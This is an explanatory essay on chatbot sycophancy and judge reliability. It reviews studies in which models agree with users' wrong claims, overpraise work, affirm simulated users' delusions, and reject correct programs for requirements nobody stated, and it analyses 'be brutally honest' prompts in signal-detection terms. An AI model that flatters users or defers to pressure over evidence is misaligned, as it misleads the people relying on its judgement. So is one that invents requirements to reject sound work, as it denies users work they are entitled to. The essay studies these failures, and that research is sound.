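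The exceptions depended on who was rating. When users made wrong claims about morals or relationships, raters in Chatbot Arena favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while those in Community Alignment slightly favoured the less agreeable one. The researchers point out that data rewarding agreement for good reasons may still do harm, because a model may learn to agree more generally.

Chatbots can also learn sycophancy from AI raters, which developers now often use in place of people. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write grading instructions for 20 values such as empathy and supportiveness, without mentioning sycophancy. The instructions for "social harmony" rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". A small Llama model trained on the 20 sets of instructions agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9%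 when the instructions favoured the opposite values. The researchers had picked values likely to have this effect, and values picked at random gave mixed results. The experiment therefore shows that AI raters can cause sycophancy, but gives little indication of how much of the sycophancy in real chatbots comes from them.

### Too much weight on any assertion

Shapira and colleagues propose a different explanation. Models constantly revise their answers based on what is in the context, which they must do to use a search result or accept a correction. On this view, sycophancy about facts happens when the same process gives too much weight to a bare assertion, whether it comes from the user or another source.

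They tested four frontier models, two from OpenAI (GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna) and two from Anthropic (Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5), on multiple-choice questions that each model could answer correctly. Another model picked the most plausible wrong answer to each question, and they added a sentence supporting that answer to the prompt. The sentence attributed the answer to the user, a friend, a professor, a textbook, several independent sources or a lookup tool.

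All of these sources drew the models towards the wrong answer, but credible ones such as professors and textbooks did so far more often than the user, and the lookup tool was especially influential. The models also followed a source more often as its accuracy stated in the prompt rose from 20% to 50% to 90%. When the user and a professor backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually sided with the professor, whereas a model set on pleasing the user would have sided with the user.

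The models still followed an unsupported claim more often when the user presented it as their own than when they attributed it to someone else, such as a friend. This could be some remaining flattery, or the models may treat second-hand opinions as weaker evidence.

The researchers then tested whether it mattered who would see the answer. They told the models either that the user would see it and might respond, or that only a private grader would see it. In both cases, they said that the score depended only on factual correctness. The user's wrong belief shifted the answers by about the same amount either way. To check that the models had taken in the instructions, they asked them who would see their answer and gave them a points game in which the best move depended on who would see it.

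This is good evidence that the models were not working out what would please the reader for each answer. It doesn't rule out training on ratings as a cause, because a habit learned from ratings could persist when the user isn't looking. The two explanations are also compatible, since one is about where the behaviour comes from and the other is about how it works. Training may have led the models to give too much weight to users' assertions.

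In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, explanations made AI judges of image questions more lenient even though no user expressed an opinion, which fits the second explanation well. Cai and colleagues also tried arguments built on 41 persuasion techniques, including threats, and on average these worked no better than a plain justification. Explanations borrowed from a different question made all 14 judges stricter, so the extra text helped an answer only if it supported that answer. Knowing the right answer protected the judges only partly. On 70 easy questions, which the judges themselves answered correctly 93% of the time, persuasive arguments still lowered the rejection of wrong answers from 84% to 77%. Two judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, instead rejected more wrong answers on the main set when they saw an explanation, but Luna was misled on a second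 set of images.

### Less sycophantic or more stubborn

If sycophancy is part of a useful process, a model may score well on sycophancy tests just because it seldom changes its answers. Shapira and colleagues checked this by adding questions that the models had first got wrong and suggesting the right answer. These questions made up half the set.

| Model | Adopts the user's suggestion | Adopts a credible source's suggestion |
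|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 21% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 78% | 98% |

Half the suggestions were correct, so these rates don't measure how often the models accepted falsehoods, and the first column alone can't establish that Opus 5 is the better model, although it looks much better there. The second column shows that Opus 5 also ignored most of what credible sources told it. Even if it accepted only correct suggestions from them, it rejected nearly half of the correct ones. Sonnet 5 accepted too many suggestions from users. Even if it accepted all their correct suggestions, it must also have accepted more than half of their wrong ones.

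Opus 5 may have been more confident in its first answers, perhaps with good reason, and a more confident model should change its answers less no matter who is speaking. To rule out this explanation, the researchers compared each model with itself, with and without an instruction against sycophancy. One instruction was to avoid being overly agreeable and to consider whether a claim was correct before agreeing. A longer one was to put truthfulness ahead of approval and not to change an answer merely because the user pushed back.

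Both instructions mentioned only the user, but the models also became less willing to accept answers from experts, textbooks and tools, including correct answers to questions they had got wrong. In the frontier models, the drop for users and the drop for credible sources had a correlation of 0.87, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship. That figure comes from only four models and two instructions, but the correlation was similar, at 0.90, in two small open models. So the instructions seem to have worked largely by making the models less willing to change their answers in general, and less by helping them distinguish unsupported opinion from good evidence.

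The researchers found the same overlap inside the two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They identified 1,000 of the several billion weights (the numbers a network learns in training) that supported sycophantic answers, and set them to zero. Under the user pressure they had used to find these weights, Llama then abandoned 37.5% of its answers, down from 57.4%, and Qwen 29.4%, down from 51.3%. General abilities hardly changed, but both models also accepted fewer corrections from reliable sources. When the researchers searched again using only examples with reliable sources and no user opinion, about a third of the weights were the same, compared with only about 1% in a search based on plain factual recall.

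Buchan found a similar trade-off with a different method, which pushes a model's internal activity away from agreement. The method nearly eliminated agreement on questions like cats versus dogs, but it also cut agreement with true statements, such as "the Earth is round", by 20%.

### Wishes, distress and profiles

Wanting an answer to be B is no evidence that it is, so a user's wishes would have no effect if sycophancy were only a matter of overrating evidence. Shapira and colleagues tested sentences such as "I'd be pleased if you said B" on the two small models, before removing any weights. Llama gave way 57.7% of the time, about as often as it did to stated beliefs and doubts. Qwen gave way 73.6% of the time, compared with 51.3% for beliefs and doubts. Perhaps these models favour any option that the prompt singles out, which would be a much cruder process than weighing evidence. Both models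 are old and weak by current standards, and the researchers report no such figures for the frontier models.

The second explanation also does little to explain praise for a user's own work. Removing the 1,000 weights made the models defer less on facts, but it did not consistently reduce overly positive feedback on solutions, arguments and poems. On average, such feedback stayed level in Llama and became more common in Qwen. A chatbot that has stopped deferring on facts may therefore still overpraise an essay.

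Huang, Fu and Ren measured how users' emotions and hopes affect models' personal and moral judgements. They gave nine open models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, the same situations with different lines added. Some situations were statements that rested on an unsupported assumption, such as a guess about what a partner was thinking. Others were posts to an online forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong. The table shows, in percentage points, how much each line changed the share of replies that sided with the user.

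| The added line | Unsupported statements | Forum posts |
|---|---|---|
| asks for reassurance | +22.4 | +15.3 |
| expresses distress | −0.8 | +5.2 |
| asks for an independent judgement | −19.6 | −4.2 |

Asking for reassurance that the user was right had by far the largest effect on the verdict in the user's favour, and the effect held when the researchers reworded the request. The user's distress made little difference for the unsupported statements, and that small effect changed direction with rewording.

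The effect of a user's confidence is less clear, because the study gives no average figure for it. Sounding modest may not get a user a franker answer. On the unsupported statements, several models were much more agreeable after "I may be wrong, but I think this statement is true" than after a request for independent judgement. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which a user's stated confidence affected how readily models gave way, and "I believe" swayed them more than a report of someone else's belief. According to *SWAYed by False Premises* (2026), Dubois and colleagues found considerably more sycophancy when users made statements than when they asked questions.

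For *SyPS*, the researchers chose statements and posts for which siding with the user counted as the wrong answer. The figures therefore show how often the models approved what they shouldn't have, but not whether asking for reassurance also got more approval for users who deserved it. If it did, the request may only have lowered the models' threshold for approval. The forum's verdict is also a majority opinion, and there may be good reasons for a model's answer to differ from it.

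A user can affect the verdict without saying anything about the work. Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a one-paragraph profile of an invented user before a message written for that user. This raised inappropriate agreement in all 14 models, by 7 percentage points on average, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference. A long conversation between the profile and the question weakened the effect, but an earlier conversation full of personal details also raised agreement slightly on its own. Stored memories and the "about you" box in ChatGPT's settings supply this kind of information, though usually in a messier form than the experiment's profiles.

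### Hearing one's own opinion back

If a verdict follows the user's hopes, it contains information about those hopes, which the user already had. The likelihood ratio that matters to the user therefore has to hold the user's own attitude fixed:

likelihood ratio for the user = P(verdict | sound, user's attitude) ÷ P(verdict | unsound, user's attitude)

Suppose a chatbot praises every essay whose author seems hopeful and no others. Authors have some idea of how good their work is, so say they seem hopeful about 90% of sound essays and 60% of unsound ones. For a stranger who sees only the verdicts, praise has a likelihood ratio of 0.90 ÷ 0.60 = 1.5, which makes it weak evidence that an essay is sound. For a hopeful author the ratio is exactly 1, because the chatbot would have praised the essay whether or not it was sound. A company could test this chatbot on thousands of users' essays and truthfully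 report that it praised the better ones more often, even though no author could learn anything about their own essay from the praise.

Real chatbots respond to both the work and the user. The next example uses invented rates. In it, the chatbot separates sound from unsound work equally well whatever the user's attitude (d′ is about 1.05), and the attitude changes only its threshold for calling work sound.

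| What the user shows | Approves sound | Approves unsound | Ratio for an approval | Factor against, for a criticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hope | 90% | 59% | 1.5 | 4.1 |
| Nothing | 70% | 30% | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Dislike | 40% | 10% | 4.0 | 1.5 |

A verdict is strongest when it goes against what the user seemed to want. Criticism of an essay that the user plainly loves is worth taking seriously, and so is praise for one that the user claimed to dislike. Pretending to dislike one's own essay makes praise more informative and criticism less so, but it doesn't make the chatbot a better judge. If the verdict reverses whenever the user reverses their stated opinion, it isn't evidence of the essay's quality.

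Removing sycophancy would not entirely solve this problem. In the earlier example, the model correctly raised its estimate for option A from 4% to 11% after being told that the user favoured A. The 11% is sensible for someone who wants an estimate that combines the model's information with the user's opinion. But a user who treats it as a second opinion and adds it to their own is counting their own guess twice. *SWAYed by False Premises* cites studies in which too much agreement made people more confident without necessarily bringing them closer to the truth.

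A user who wants an independent opinion needs the 4% the model would have given before hearing their view. They should therefore leave out which answer they favour, who wrote the work and how much they hope it succeeds. They should still include facts and arguments the model lacks, because those are legitimate reasons for it to change its answer.

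## What a better prompt can and cannot change

A user who has hidden their own opinion of the work may still worry that the chatbot is too kind. The usual remedy is an instruction about attitude, such as "be brutally honest". A sceptic could argue that this can't work:

- An instruction about attitude contains no facts about the work.
- A verdict can separate sound work from unsound work only as well as the model can judge from its context.
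- Instructions about attitude mainly move the threshold, which is how much merit the judge requires before it approves.
- So such instructions can't make an unreliable judge reliable.

The opening claim is hard to dispute. The instruction "Be brutally honest" is the same whether the user pastes in a valid proof or a broken one, so it contains no information about whether the proof is valid. The argument therefore depends on the claims about ability and threshold, and on what a user needs from a "reliable" judge.

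### The same judge with a higher threshold

The flattering chatbot from the earlier examples approves 95% of sound theories and 80% of unsound ones, which gives it a d′ of 0.80. Suppose a harsh prompt cuts its approval of unsound theories to 10% and leaves d′ where it was. The formula for d′ then fixes how many sound theories it approves:

z(H) = d′ + z(F) = 0.80 − 1.28 = −0.48, so H is about 32%

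The table adds an even harsher prompt, which cuts approval of unsound theories to 1%.

| Prompt | Approves sound | Approves unsound | Ratio for an approval | Factor against, for a criticism | A 2% chance becomes, after approval | After criticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 80% | 1.19 | 4.0 | 2.4% | 0.5% |
| Harsh | 32% | 10% | 3.2 | 1.3 | 6% | 1.5% |
| Extremely harsh | 6% | 1% | about 6 | 1.06 | about 11% | 1.9% |

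Asking a chatbot for brutal honesty makes its praise stronger evidence and its criticism weaker evidence, which is awkward for people who ask because they want to hear about faults. If an essay has a 50% chance of being sound, criticism from a chatbot that wasn't asked to be harsh lowers that chance to 20%. Criticism from the harsh version lowers it only to 43%, because the harsh version criticises most sound essays too.

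The sceptic's conclusion needs some care here. An approval from the extremely harsh version is about as strong as one from the selective judge, which had a d′ of 1.53 and a ratio of 6. So moving the threshold can make approvals fairly strong evidence without any gain in discrimination. The price is that the harsh version approves 6% of sound theories where the selective judge approves 60%. Someone with 500 business ideas who needs only one good one might accept that, though an author with a single essay probably wouldn't. (The last row also relies on the far tails of the bell curves, where real models are least likely to fit the theory.)

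No threshold can make a judge's approvals and criticisms both strong evidence. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of sound work a judge approves and the share of unsound work it rejects. Random guessing scores 50%, the unprompted chatbot 57.5%, and the harsh version 61%. At a d′ of 0.80, no threshold scores above about 66%.

### Evidence that wording moves the threshold

The worked example assumed that the prompt did not change d′. Mazaheri and Mazaheri (2026), in *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency*, measured both d′ and the threshold. They had three open models check step-by-step solutions to mathematics problems; human annotators had marked 465 of the solutions correct and 929 faulty. Before some checks, they added to the context a finished exchange in which the model had checked a solution to a different problem and then written a corrected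 one. They compared this with an unrelated exchange of the same length.

After the checking exchange, the models raised fewer false alarms about correct solutions in all 15 combinations of three models and five wordings, with drops of 2.8 to 11.5 percentage points. Compared with no earlier exchange, the threshold was more lenient in all 15, and the shift remained significant in 13 after correction for multiple tests. None of the 15 showed a detectable gain in d′. A small gain is still possible, because the estimated change in d′ was slightly positive in 13 combinations and the design was half as sensitive to changes in d′ as to changes in threshold. When Mazaheri and Mazaheri let two of the models reason before answering, the threshold moved again and the change in d′ was almost exactly zero.

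Leniency happened to help because Ministral-3-14B had been rejecting 69.1% of the correct solutions. One author read 50 of those rejections and judged 41 of them simply wrong. In one, the model marked a calculation as correct and then faulted its handling of units. After the checking exchange, the model rejected 62.6% of correct solutions and approved 4.3% of faulty ones, up from 3.1%. Calculated from these rates, the factor against a solution after a rejection rose from 1.4 to 1.5, and the ratio for an approval fell from about 10 to about 9. This is the reverse of the trade in the table above.

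The main experiment is about context and only indirectly about instructions, because nobody asked the models to be lenient. A preliminary test in the same study used instructions closer to "be brutally honest". In one version, the models were told that such solutions very rarely contain subtle errors and that reviewers get more criticism for false alarms than for missed errors. This cut false alarms by 13.9 points in Ministral-3-14B and 4.1 in Qwen3.6-27B, with no clear effect in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. An instruction to be strict raised false alarms in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B by 12.3 points, but just restating the task raised them by 6.8. Two Gemma 4 models barely responded to any of these wordings. The results for this test are only false-alarm rates, so they can't rule out a change in d′, but they suggest that the same instruction about attitude can affect one model strongly and another hardly at all.

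Asking for more detail can raise the threshold even if the prompt never mentions strictness. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave five models a description of what a program should do and either a correct or a buggy program. One prompt asked only for "Yes" or "No", another also asked for an explanation, and the longest asked the model to explain and fix any program it rejected. The table gives the results for three of the models on HumanEval, a standard set of short programming tasks.

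| Model | Prompt | Rejects correct programs | Accepts buggy programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes or no | 26.2% | 2.4% |
| | Explain | 58.5% | 0% |
| | Explain and fix | 73.2% | 0% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | Yes or no | 26.2% | 2.4% |
| | Explain | 34.1% | 1.2% |
| | Explain and fix | 36.0% | 0.6% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | Yes or no | 35.9% | 6.7% |
| | Explain | 31.1% | 14.6% |
| | Explain and fix | 48.8% | 4.9% |

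A rejection from GPT-4o lowered the odds that a program was correct by a factor of 3.7 with the shortest prompt, but by a factor of only 1.4 with the longest. With the longest prompt, GPT-4o accepted no buggy programs, only four fewer than with the shortest, while the number of correct programs it rejected rose from 43 to 120.

When asked only to explain, Mistral instead became more lenient. In one case, a model seems to have lost the ability to tell correct programs from buggy ones. On 40 harder pairs of programs, Llama-3.1-8B with the longest prompt accepted 22.5% of the correct programs and 30% of the buggy ones. All five models are now old, and the effects may differ in size in current ones.

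Asking for reasons made verdicts worse. The longest prompt requested the verdict before the reasons, so the reasons couldn't inform it, but the request to explain and repair faults may have influenced it by suggesting that there were some. Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 explanations for wrongful rejections. In 48.2% of them, the reason given was a supposed error in the program's logic, often without an example of the program failing, and in 14.1% it was a broken requirement that the task had never stated.

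A much larger experiment supports the sceptic by analogy. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) studied how 13 models decide which requests to refuse. In their version of signal detection, d′ measures how well a model's refusals separate unsafe requests from safe ones, and the threshold measures how readily it refuses. They wrote eight types of system prompt, each with a different priority, such as answering directly, refusing harm or relying on evidence.

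In Gupta and Tanwisuth's tests, the choice of model accounted for about 91% of the variation in d′ that the other factors left unexplained, and the type of prompt for only 8%. For the threshold, the type of prompt accounted for 29%. Every model refused more readily under prompts about refusing than under prompts about answering. Making the instructions more explicit also raised refusals, while average d′ stayed between 2.35 and 2.41. The small effect of prompt type on d′ was not one a user would guess, since prompts to rely on evidence gave the lowest average. These results support only the general pattern, because deciding whether to refuse a request is a different task from deciding whether a proof is valid, and the study tested the three newest models on only about 30 requests each.

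People who try harsh prompts informally tend to take lower scores as a sign of better judgement. In *LLM-as-a-Judge*, Overton had a model rate explanations written by itself and three others. Its scores were mostly close to the maximum, even though the prompt already asked for "very critical" evaluations. After he added three lines telling it to be an extremely harsh but fair evaluator, the scores fell and spread out. An editor's note on the post credits the harsh judge with finding flaws it had glossed over before. But Overton had no answer key, so the wider spread could be finer judgement or just noise.

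His figures show that the drop was uneven. Average coherence scores fell by 0.4 to 0.5 points for three of the models, but by 1.2 for GPT-OSS, which was also the judge and went from third place to a distant last. The harsh prompt may have revealed that GPT-OSS's own explanations really were less coherent, or it may have introduced a new error.

### What a model could work out but doesn't

The claim that a verdict is limited by what the model can judge from its context has an exact counterpart in information theory, the data-processing inequality:

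I(soundness; verdict) ≤ I(soundness; what the judge has)

I stands for mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. "What the judge has" covers its context and whatever it learned in training. If a distinction is absent from both, no amount of thinking can add it to the verdict.

Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, use this inequality to explain a failure they observed. An AI system was asked what it usually costs to add a second floor to a house. It retrieved three passages and answered that they didn't contain enough information to tell. A judge model given only this answer found no errors in three separate runs. When it was also given the passages, it identified one with a range of $100 to $300 per square foot. Adding "Be brutally honest" to the prompt might have made the judge reject the answer without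 seeing the passages, but it would then have been just as likely to reject the same answer if the passages really didn't contain the information.

But the inequality limits an ideal judge, and real chatbots often fall short of that limit. For example, the instruction "try dividing it by small primes first" can keep a chatbot from calling 391 prime. The instruction contains no facts about 391, and the digits already determine the factors, so finding them adds no new information in the sense of the inequality. Finding them still improves the verdict, because the chatbot had not worked them out before. The sceptic's claim is therefore true of what a model could judge with unlimited effort, but misleading if it suggests that every verdict already reflects everything the model could have worked out.

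The same gap appears when a chatbot goes along with a claim it can recognise as wrong. Luthra (2026), in *Models Can Critique Delusions in Isolation but Revert to Affirming Them*, ran conversations between models and simulated users with delusional beliefs, mostly using Claude Haiku 5.5. The model affirmed claims that it criticised correctly when he presented them on their own. When told to "be honest" in the fourth turn, it explicitly disagreed, but it went back to agreeing within a few turns once the simulated user resumed the original line. Luthra suspects that the model's earlier agreement, which was still in the context, outweighed the short correction. He hasn't tested this explanation, but if it is correct, it would be a reason to ask in a fresh chat.

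An instruction is more likely to work if the model already has the missing fact in its context and only needs to report it. When a coding agent (a model that writes and runs programs with little supervision) tries to open a missing file, it normally has the error message in its context afterwards. An instruction to report every obstacle could therefore make the agent's account of its work more informative without telling it anything new about the task. The same instruction would not help it report a bug it had never noticed.

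A prompt can also limit how much of a model's judgement the user sees. *Prompt perturbation and fraction facilitation sometimes strengthen Large Language Model scores* (2025) compared 58 ways of asking Gemma 3 27B to grade 2,780 health and life science articles from one to four stars, using titles and abstracts. It assessed each prompt by how well the model's ranking matched one researcher's grades. A ranking stays the same if every score falls equally, so this measure detects changes in how well the model separates stronger articles from weaker ones, but not a uniform change in strictness.

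In a typical run with whole-number scores, the model gave three stars to about 95% of the articles, so the scores did little to distinguish them. Wordings that allowed fractional scores tended to improve the match, probably because the model no longer had to round away small differences. Averaging over several wordings with the same meaning also helped. Asking for the lowest plausible score, the instruction most like "be brutal", lowered the scores but made the match worse.

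The effects of wording were hard to predict. Among prompts with the same meaning, the correlation with the researcher's grades ranged from 0.176 to 0.279, and the wordings that worked best for Gemma were almost the worst for a small ChatGPT model. Even 0.279 is a weak correlation, and the grades are one person's subjective judgement, described in the study as an imperfect standard. Still, the study is a counterexample to the idea that wording can move only the threshold.

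An instruction can also raise discrimination without adding facts by keeping the threshold the same for all users. An invented chatbot in the discussion of sycophancy approved 90% of sound work and 59% of unsound work from users who showed hope, but 40% and 10% from users who showed dislike. Its d′ was about 1.05 for each group. If half of all users show hope and half show dislike, regardless of the quality of their work, the chatbot approves 65% of sound work and 34.5% of unsound work overall, for a d′ of only 0.78. An instruction that made it treat everyone as it treats users who show neither hope nor dislike would raise the overall d′ to 1.05.

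That would help a teacher who compares verdicts on a whole class. A single author who always sounds hopeful would get stricter verdicts, but they would be no better at separating good work from bad, because the author's attitude never varied.

### The best case for instructions

The most impressive results for prompting come from conversations where a user pushes for agreement. Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) wrote 500 scenarios for *FIGS*. In each, an AI-simulated user sends the model under test five messages and receives five replies. In one scenario, a team lead with no evidence of intent insists that a colleague missed a deadline on purpose. An AI judge scores each conversation on sycophancy and, separately, on whether the model acknowledged what the user had shared, such as frustration or fear.

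Eight models failed on sycophancy in 26% to 64% of the relevant scenarios under an ordinary system prompt. The researchers then tried a prompt that put accuracy first. They also tested four of the models with a tuned prompt, which kept the rules about holding a position under pressure and drawing proportionate conclusions but asked for appropriate warmth instead of a neutral tone.

| Model | Sycophancy failures, ordinary prompt | Tuned prompt | Accuracy prompt |
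|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 27.4% | 8.2% | 3.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 64.4% | 24.9% | 7.4% |

These are large improvements in models from 2026, and they lasted through whole conversations. That matters because 94% of the sycophancy failures came after the first reply. The effect of Luthra's "be honest" instruction faded within a few turns. These prompts were standing instructions and described in detail what to do under pressure. The standing format, the detail, or the different models and scenarios might explain why the improvements lasted.

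The accuracy prompt made the models' replies colder. Failures to acknowledge the user properly rose from 0.9% to 15.5% for GPT-6 Astra and from 5.5% to 41.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Under the tuned prompt, these failures stayed at or below their original level. So most of the reduction in sycophancy didn't require a harsh tone, which is a reason not to ask for "brutal" honesty.

Pulipaka and colleagues tuned the prompt by hand against the same rubric that the judge used, and the prompt's sections closely follow the rubric's rules. They therefore present it as an indication of what targeted prompting can achieve on their test, not as a recommended fix. All the scores come from one AI judge, although it agreed with human labels at least as well as people agreed with each other (0.63 on held-out conversations, against 0.60 between people, where 1 is perfect).

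The larger problem for the sceptic's argument is that most of the scenarios tempt the model to agree when it shouldn't. The failure rate is therefore roughly the rate at which the model approves unsound work, and it would also fall if the model had only become stricter. To show that the model has become better at telling sound work from unsound, the prompt has to reduce unwarranted agreement without reducing warranted agreement.

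*FIGS* tests this. One of its rules requires the model to change its position when the user produces real evidence, such as a verified message in which the colleague admits to causing the delay deliberately. With the accuracy prompt, the average rate of giving in to mere pressure fell from 33% to 5%, and the judge never found a model refusing to update on good evidence. The instruction alone seems to have made the models better at distinguishing evidence from pressure, but no model broke the rule under the ordinary prompt either, so the evidence in these scenarios may have been too obvious to reveal any loss of willingness to update. Shapira and colleagues did find such a loss when the evidence was less decisive.

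The *FIGS* prompts probably improved discrimination between pressure and clear proof, while the cases in between remain open.

### Giving the judge something to check against

Many useful prompts supply material rather than set an attitude, and the sceptic's opening claim doesn't apply to them. Kumar and colleagues, who work at the company Hosho, tested judges on claims that a source text either supports or doesn't. They kept the model, instructions and scoring the same and changed only whether the judge had the source text. Three judges had a balanced accuracy of 0.565 to 0.587 without the source and 0.775 to 0.795 with it. At a neutral threshold, that corresponds to a rise in d′ from about 0.4 to about 1.6, which is larger than the difference between the flattering and the selective judge.

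The best judge without the source did much worse than the worst judge with it, even though the judges' prices differed by a factor of 10 to 17. Pasting in the relevant document is therefore likely to help a user more than switching to a more expensive model, at least for checking whether a text agrees with its source. Adding other material had mixed effects.

| What the judge received | Effect |
|---|---|
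| The most relevant 11% of the source | Found 98% as many errors as with the full source |
| The source buried among ten irrelevant documents | Found 2 to 5 percentage points fewer of the errors |
| A plausible but wrong document | False complaints per error-free answer rose from 12.4 to 20.9 |
| A statement of the requirements | 3.59 fewer false complaints per error-free answer |
| Numbered source sentences, with a citation required for each complaint | False complaints per error-free answer fell from 3.36 to 2.88 |

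Giving the judge a correct answer to compare with, called a reference answer, helped on questions with a single right answer but did harm on news summaries. Placing a correct summary beside the original article removed 82% of the precision that the article had added, and a judge given only the reference summary did no better than one given neither. A likely reason is that an article has many good summaries, so a difference from the reference is often not a fault. An answer key should help a chatbot check a sum, but a user who shows it a model essay may learn only how far their own essay differs from it.

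In the experiment that varied several inputs at once, providing the source accounted for the whole gain in errors found, while stating specific requirements did most to reduce false complaints. This fits Jin and Chen's finding that models rejected correct programs for breaking rules the models had made up, although those models did have a description of the task. The prompt "Check whether each step follows from the lines before it" gives a model less room to make up rules than "find every weakness".

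Acting on false complaints can do damage. Kumar and colleagues had a system revise its answers to requests with fixed constraints, following reports from a judge that couldn't see the task. The share of constraints it met fell from 84% to 70%. Telling it to revise without any report raised the share to 87%, and giving it a true list of its failures raised it to 90%. A harsh critic without the relevant material could easily have the same effect on an essay, because the writer would be changing things that weren't wrong. These measurements are more trustworthy than the theory around them, since only 32 of the 81 predictions the researchers tested met the standard they had set beforehand.

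Asking a model to work step by step adds no outside material, but it can still help, as trial division does with 391. When Mazaheri and Mazaheri switched on reasoning, false alarms fell from 18.5% to 6.3% in one Qwen model and from 23.2% to 5.9% in the other. They describe the models as much better auditors with reasoning on. The models produced about 18 times as much output, though, and the limit on reply length also changed, so reasoning may not account for all of the drop. For the same reason as before, a fall in false alarms alone doesn't establish a rise in d′.

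The working also has to come before the verdict. Jin and Chen cite earlier work in which prompts that asked for an analysis and then a decision did better than simple prompts. Many current chatbots reason before answering without being asked, so adding "think step by step" probably helps less than it used to. Naming the specific check the chatbot should do may still help.

Hiding who wrote the work removes one reason for the chatbot to shift its threshold for calling work good, as the poems in Sharma and colleagues' experiment suggest, but it doesn't help the chatbot understand the work. As with any instruction to ignore the user's hopes, the chatbot gets better at telling good work from bad when comparing work by different authors. For a single author, the change is mostly that the threshold no longer depends on whether the chatbot knows they wrote the work.

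A prompt can also supply a measurement. In *AI Psychosis* (2026), delusion-related language rose during chatbots' conversations with one group of simulated users, and stayed level or fell in a comparison group. The researchers then scored each new user message for such language and put the score into the chatbot's prompt. With the score included, such language fell during the first group's conversations, whether they lasted 20, 34 or 50 turns. The score was calculated separately, so the prompt did more than ask the chatbot to be careful. But the researchers also used the score to judge success, and it measured the users' language, not whether the chatbot judged their claims correctly.

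### Where the sceptic's argument fails

The argument holds for a bare demand for honesty when the model can't detect the fault from the information it has. However harsh the judge in the second-floor example had been, it would still have needed the passages. The argument's claim about ability is wrong when the model could detect the fault but its verdict doesn't reflect it, because the model hasn't done the working, the answer format leaves no room for doubt, or the model is following a user who keeps insisting. An instruction aimed at that obstacle can then improve discrimination. The claim about thresholds is a good generalisation about attitude instructions, but it has exceptions in both directions, including wordings that made discrimination worse.

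To test whether a new prompt makes the chatbot better at telling good work from flawed work, or only stricter, a user can give it two versions of a piece of work, one believed to be good and one with a serious flaw added. Each version should be scored several times under each prompt, in separate chats. Say the good version averages 8 out of 10 under the old prompt and the flawed one 7. If the new prompt changes the averages to 5 and 4, with about as much variation between runs as before, it has only made the chatbot stricter. If it changes them to 7 and 3, the chatbot has become better at telling the two apart, at least for flaws of that kind.

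## Whether a model can tell when it is wrong

When a user asks a chatbot "are you sure?", the question sounds like one request, but a useful reply can involve four different things:

- **Internal signal:** the network's activity differs between right and wrong answers, so someone who measured it could tell them apart.
- **Stated confidence:** the chatbot gives a figure, such as "90% sure", that is higher for its right answers.
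- **Re-check:** when the chatbot sees its answer again, it accepts the right ones and rejects the wrong ones.
- **Correction:** it replaces wrong answers with right ones and leaves the right ones alone.

A model can have any of these without the next.

### Two early results that seemed to conflict

The first large study was encouraging. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) had models with up to 52 billion parameters answer questions on subjects such as trivia, arithmetic and programming. They then showed a model one of its own answers, asked whether it was true, and measured the probability it gave to "True". This probability, called P(True), was usually higher for right answers than for wrong ones, and larger models did better.

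P(True) was well calibrated when the prompt included worked examples and less so without them. Adding more examples mainly improved calibration and did less to separate right answers from wrong ones, which fits the earlier evidence on thresholds. Showing the model several of its other attempts at the same question, however, did improve its judgement. Kadavath and colleagues also warned that models tend to find their own answers more plausible. P(True) is a probability inside the model that a chatbot's user normally never sees.

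In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had models answer a question, review the answer for problems, and then answer again. On a sample of 200 school mathematics problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one review and 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 75.8% to 38.1% on multiple-choice common-sense questions. GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy stayed below its starting level with all three review prompts the researchers tried, including a neutral one that told it the answer could be correct or incorrect.

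Huang and colleagues found two reasons why earlier studies had reported gains from self-correction. In some, the experimenters had used the answer key to stop the model as soon as it was right, so it could not change a right answer to a wrong one. In another, the review prompt described the task more fully than the original prompt had. When Huang and colleagues moved the fuller description into the original prompt, the score on a constrained writing task rose from 53.0 to 81.8, and asking the model to review its answers then lowered it to 75.1. A user who keeps adding requirements when asking for a check may therefore do better to put them in the first request.

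Huang and colleagues concluded that the models could not properly judge whether their reasoning was correct. But a model can judge its answers fairly well and still lose accuracy by revising them.

### When a second attempt pays

Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, gives a formula that explains how. If A is the share of first answers that are right, then:

change in accuracy = (1 − A) × share of wrong answers repaired − A × share of right answers spoiled

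Revising therefore raises accuracy only if the repair rate divided by the spoiling rate is larger than A ÷ (1 − A), the odds that the first answer was right. GPT-4's first answers were right 95.5% of the time, so those odds were about 21 to 1. Even if it had repaired half of its errors, spoiling 2.4% of its right answers would have cancelled the gain.

Two of Zhang's results show how much the starting point matters.

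| | Llama-3.1-8B, arithmetic | Llama-3.1-70B, reading questions |
|---|---|---|
| Right at first | 17.4% | 89.3% |
| Wrong answers repaired | 35.0% | 35.0% |
| Right answers spoiled | 19.1% | 5.4% |
| Change in accuracy | +25.5 points | −1.1 points |

The 70B model changed a much smaller share of its right answers to wrong ones and corrected the same share of its wrong answers, but it lost accuracy because it had so many more right answers to begin with.

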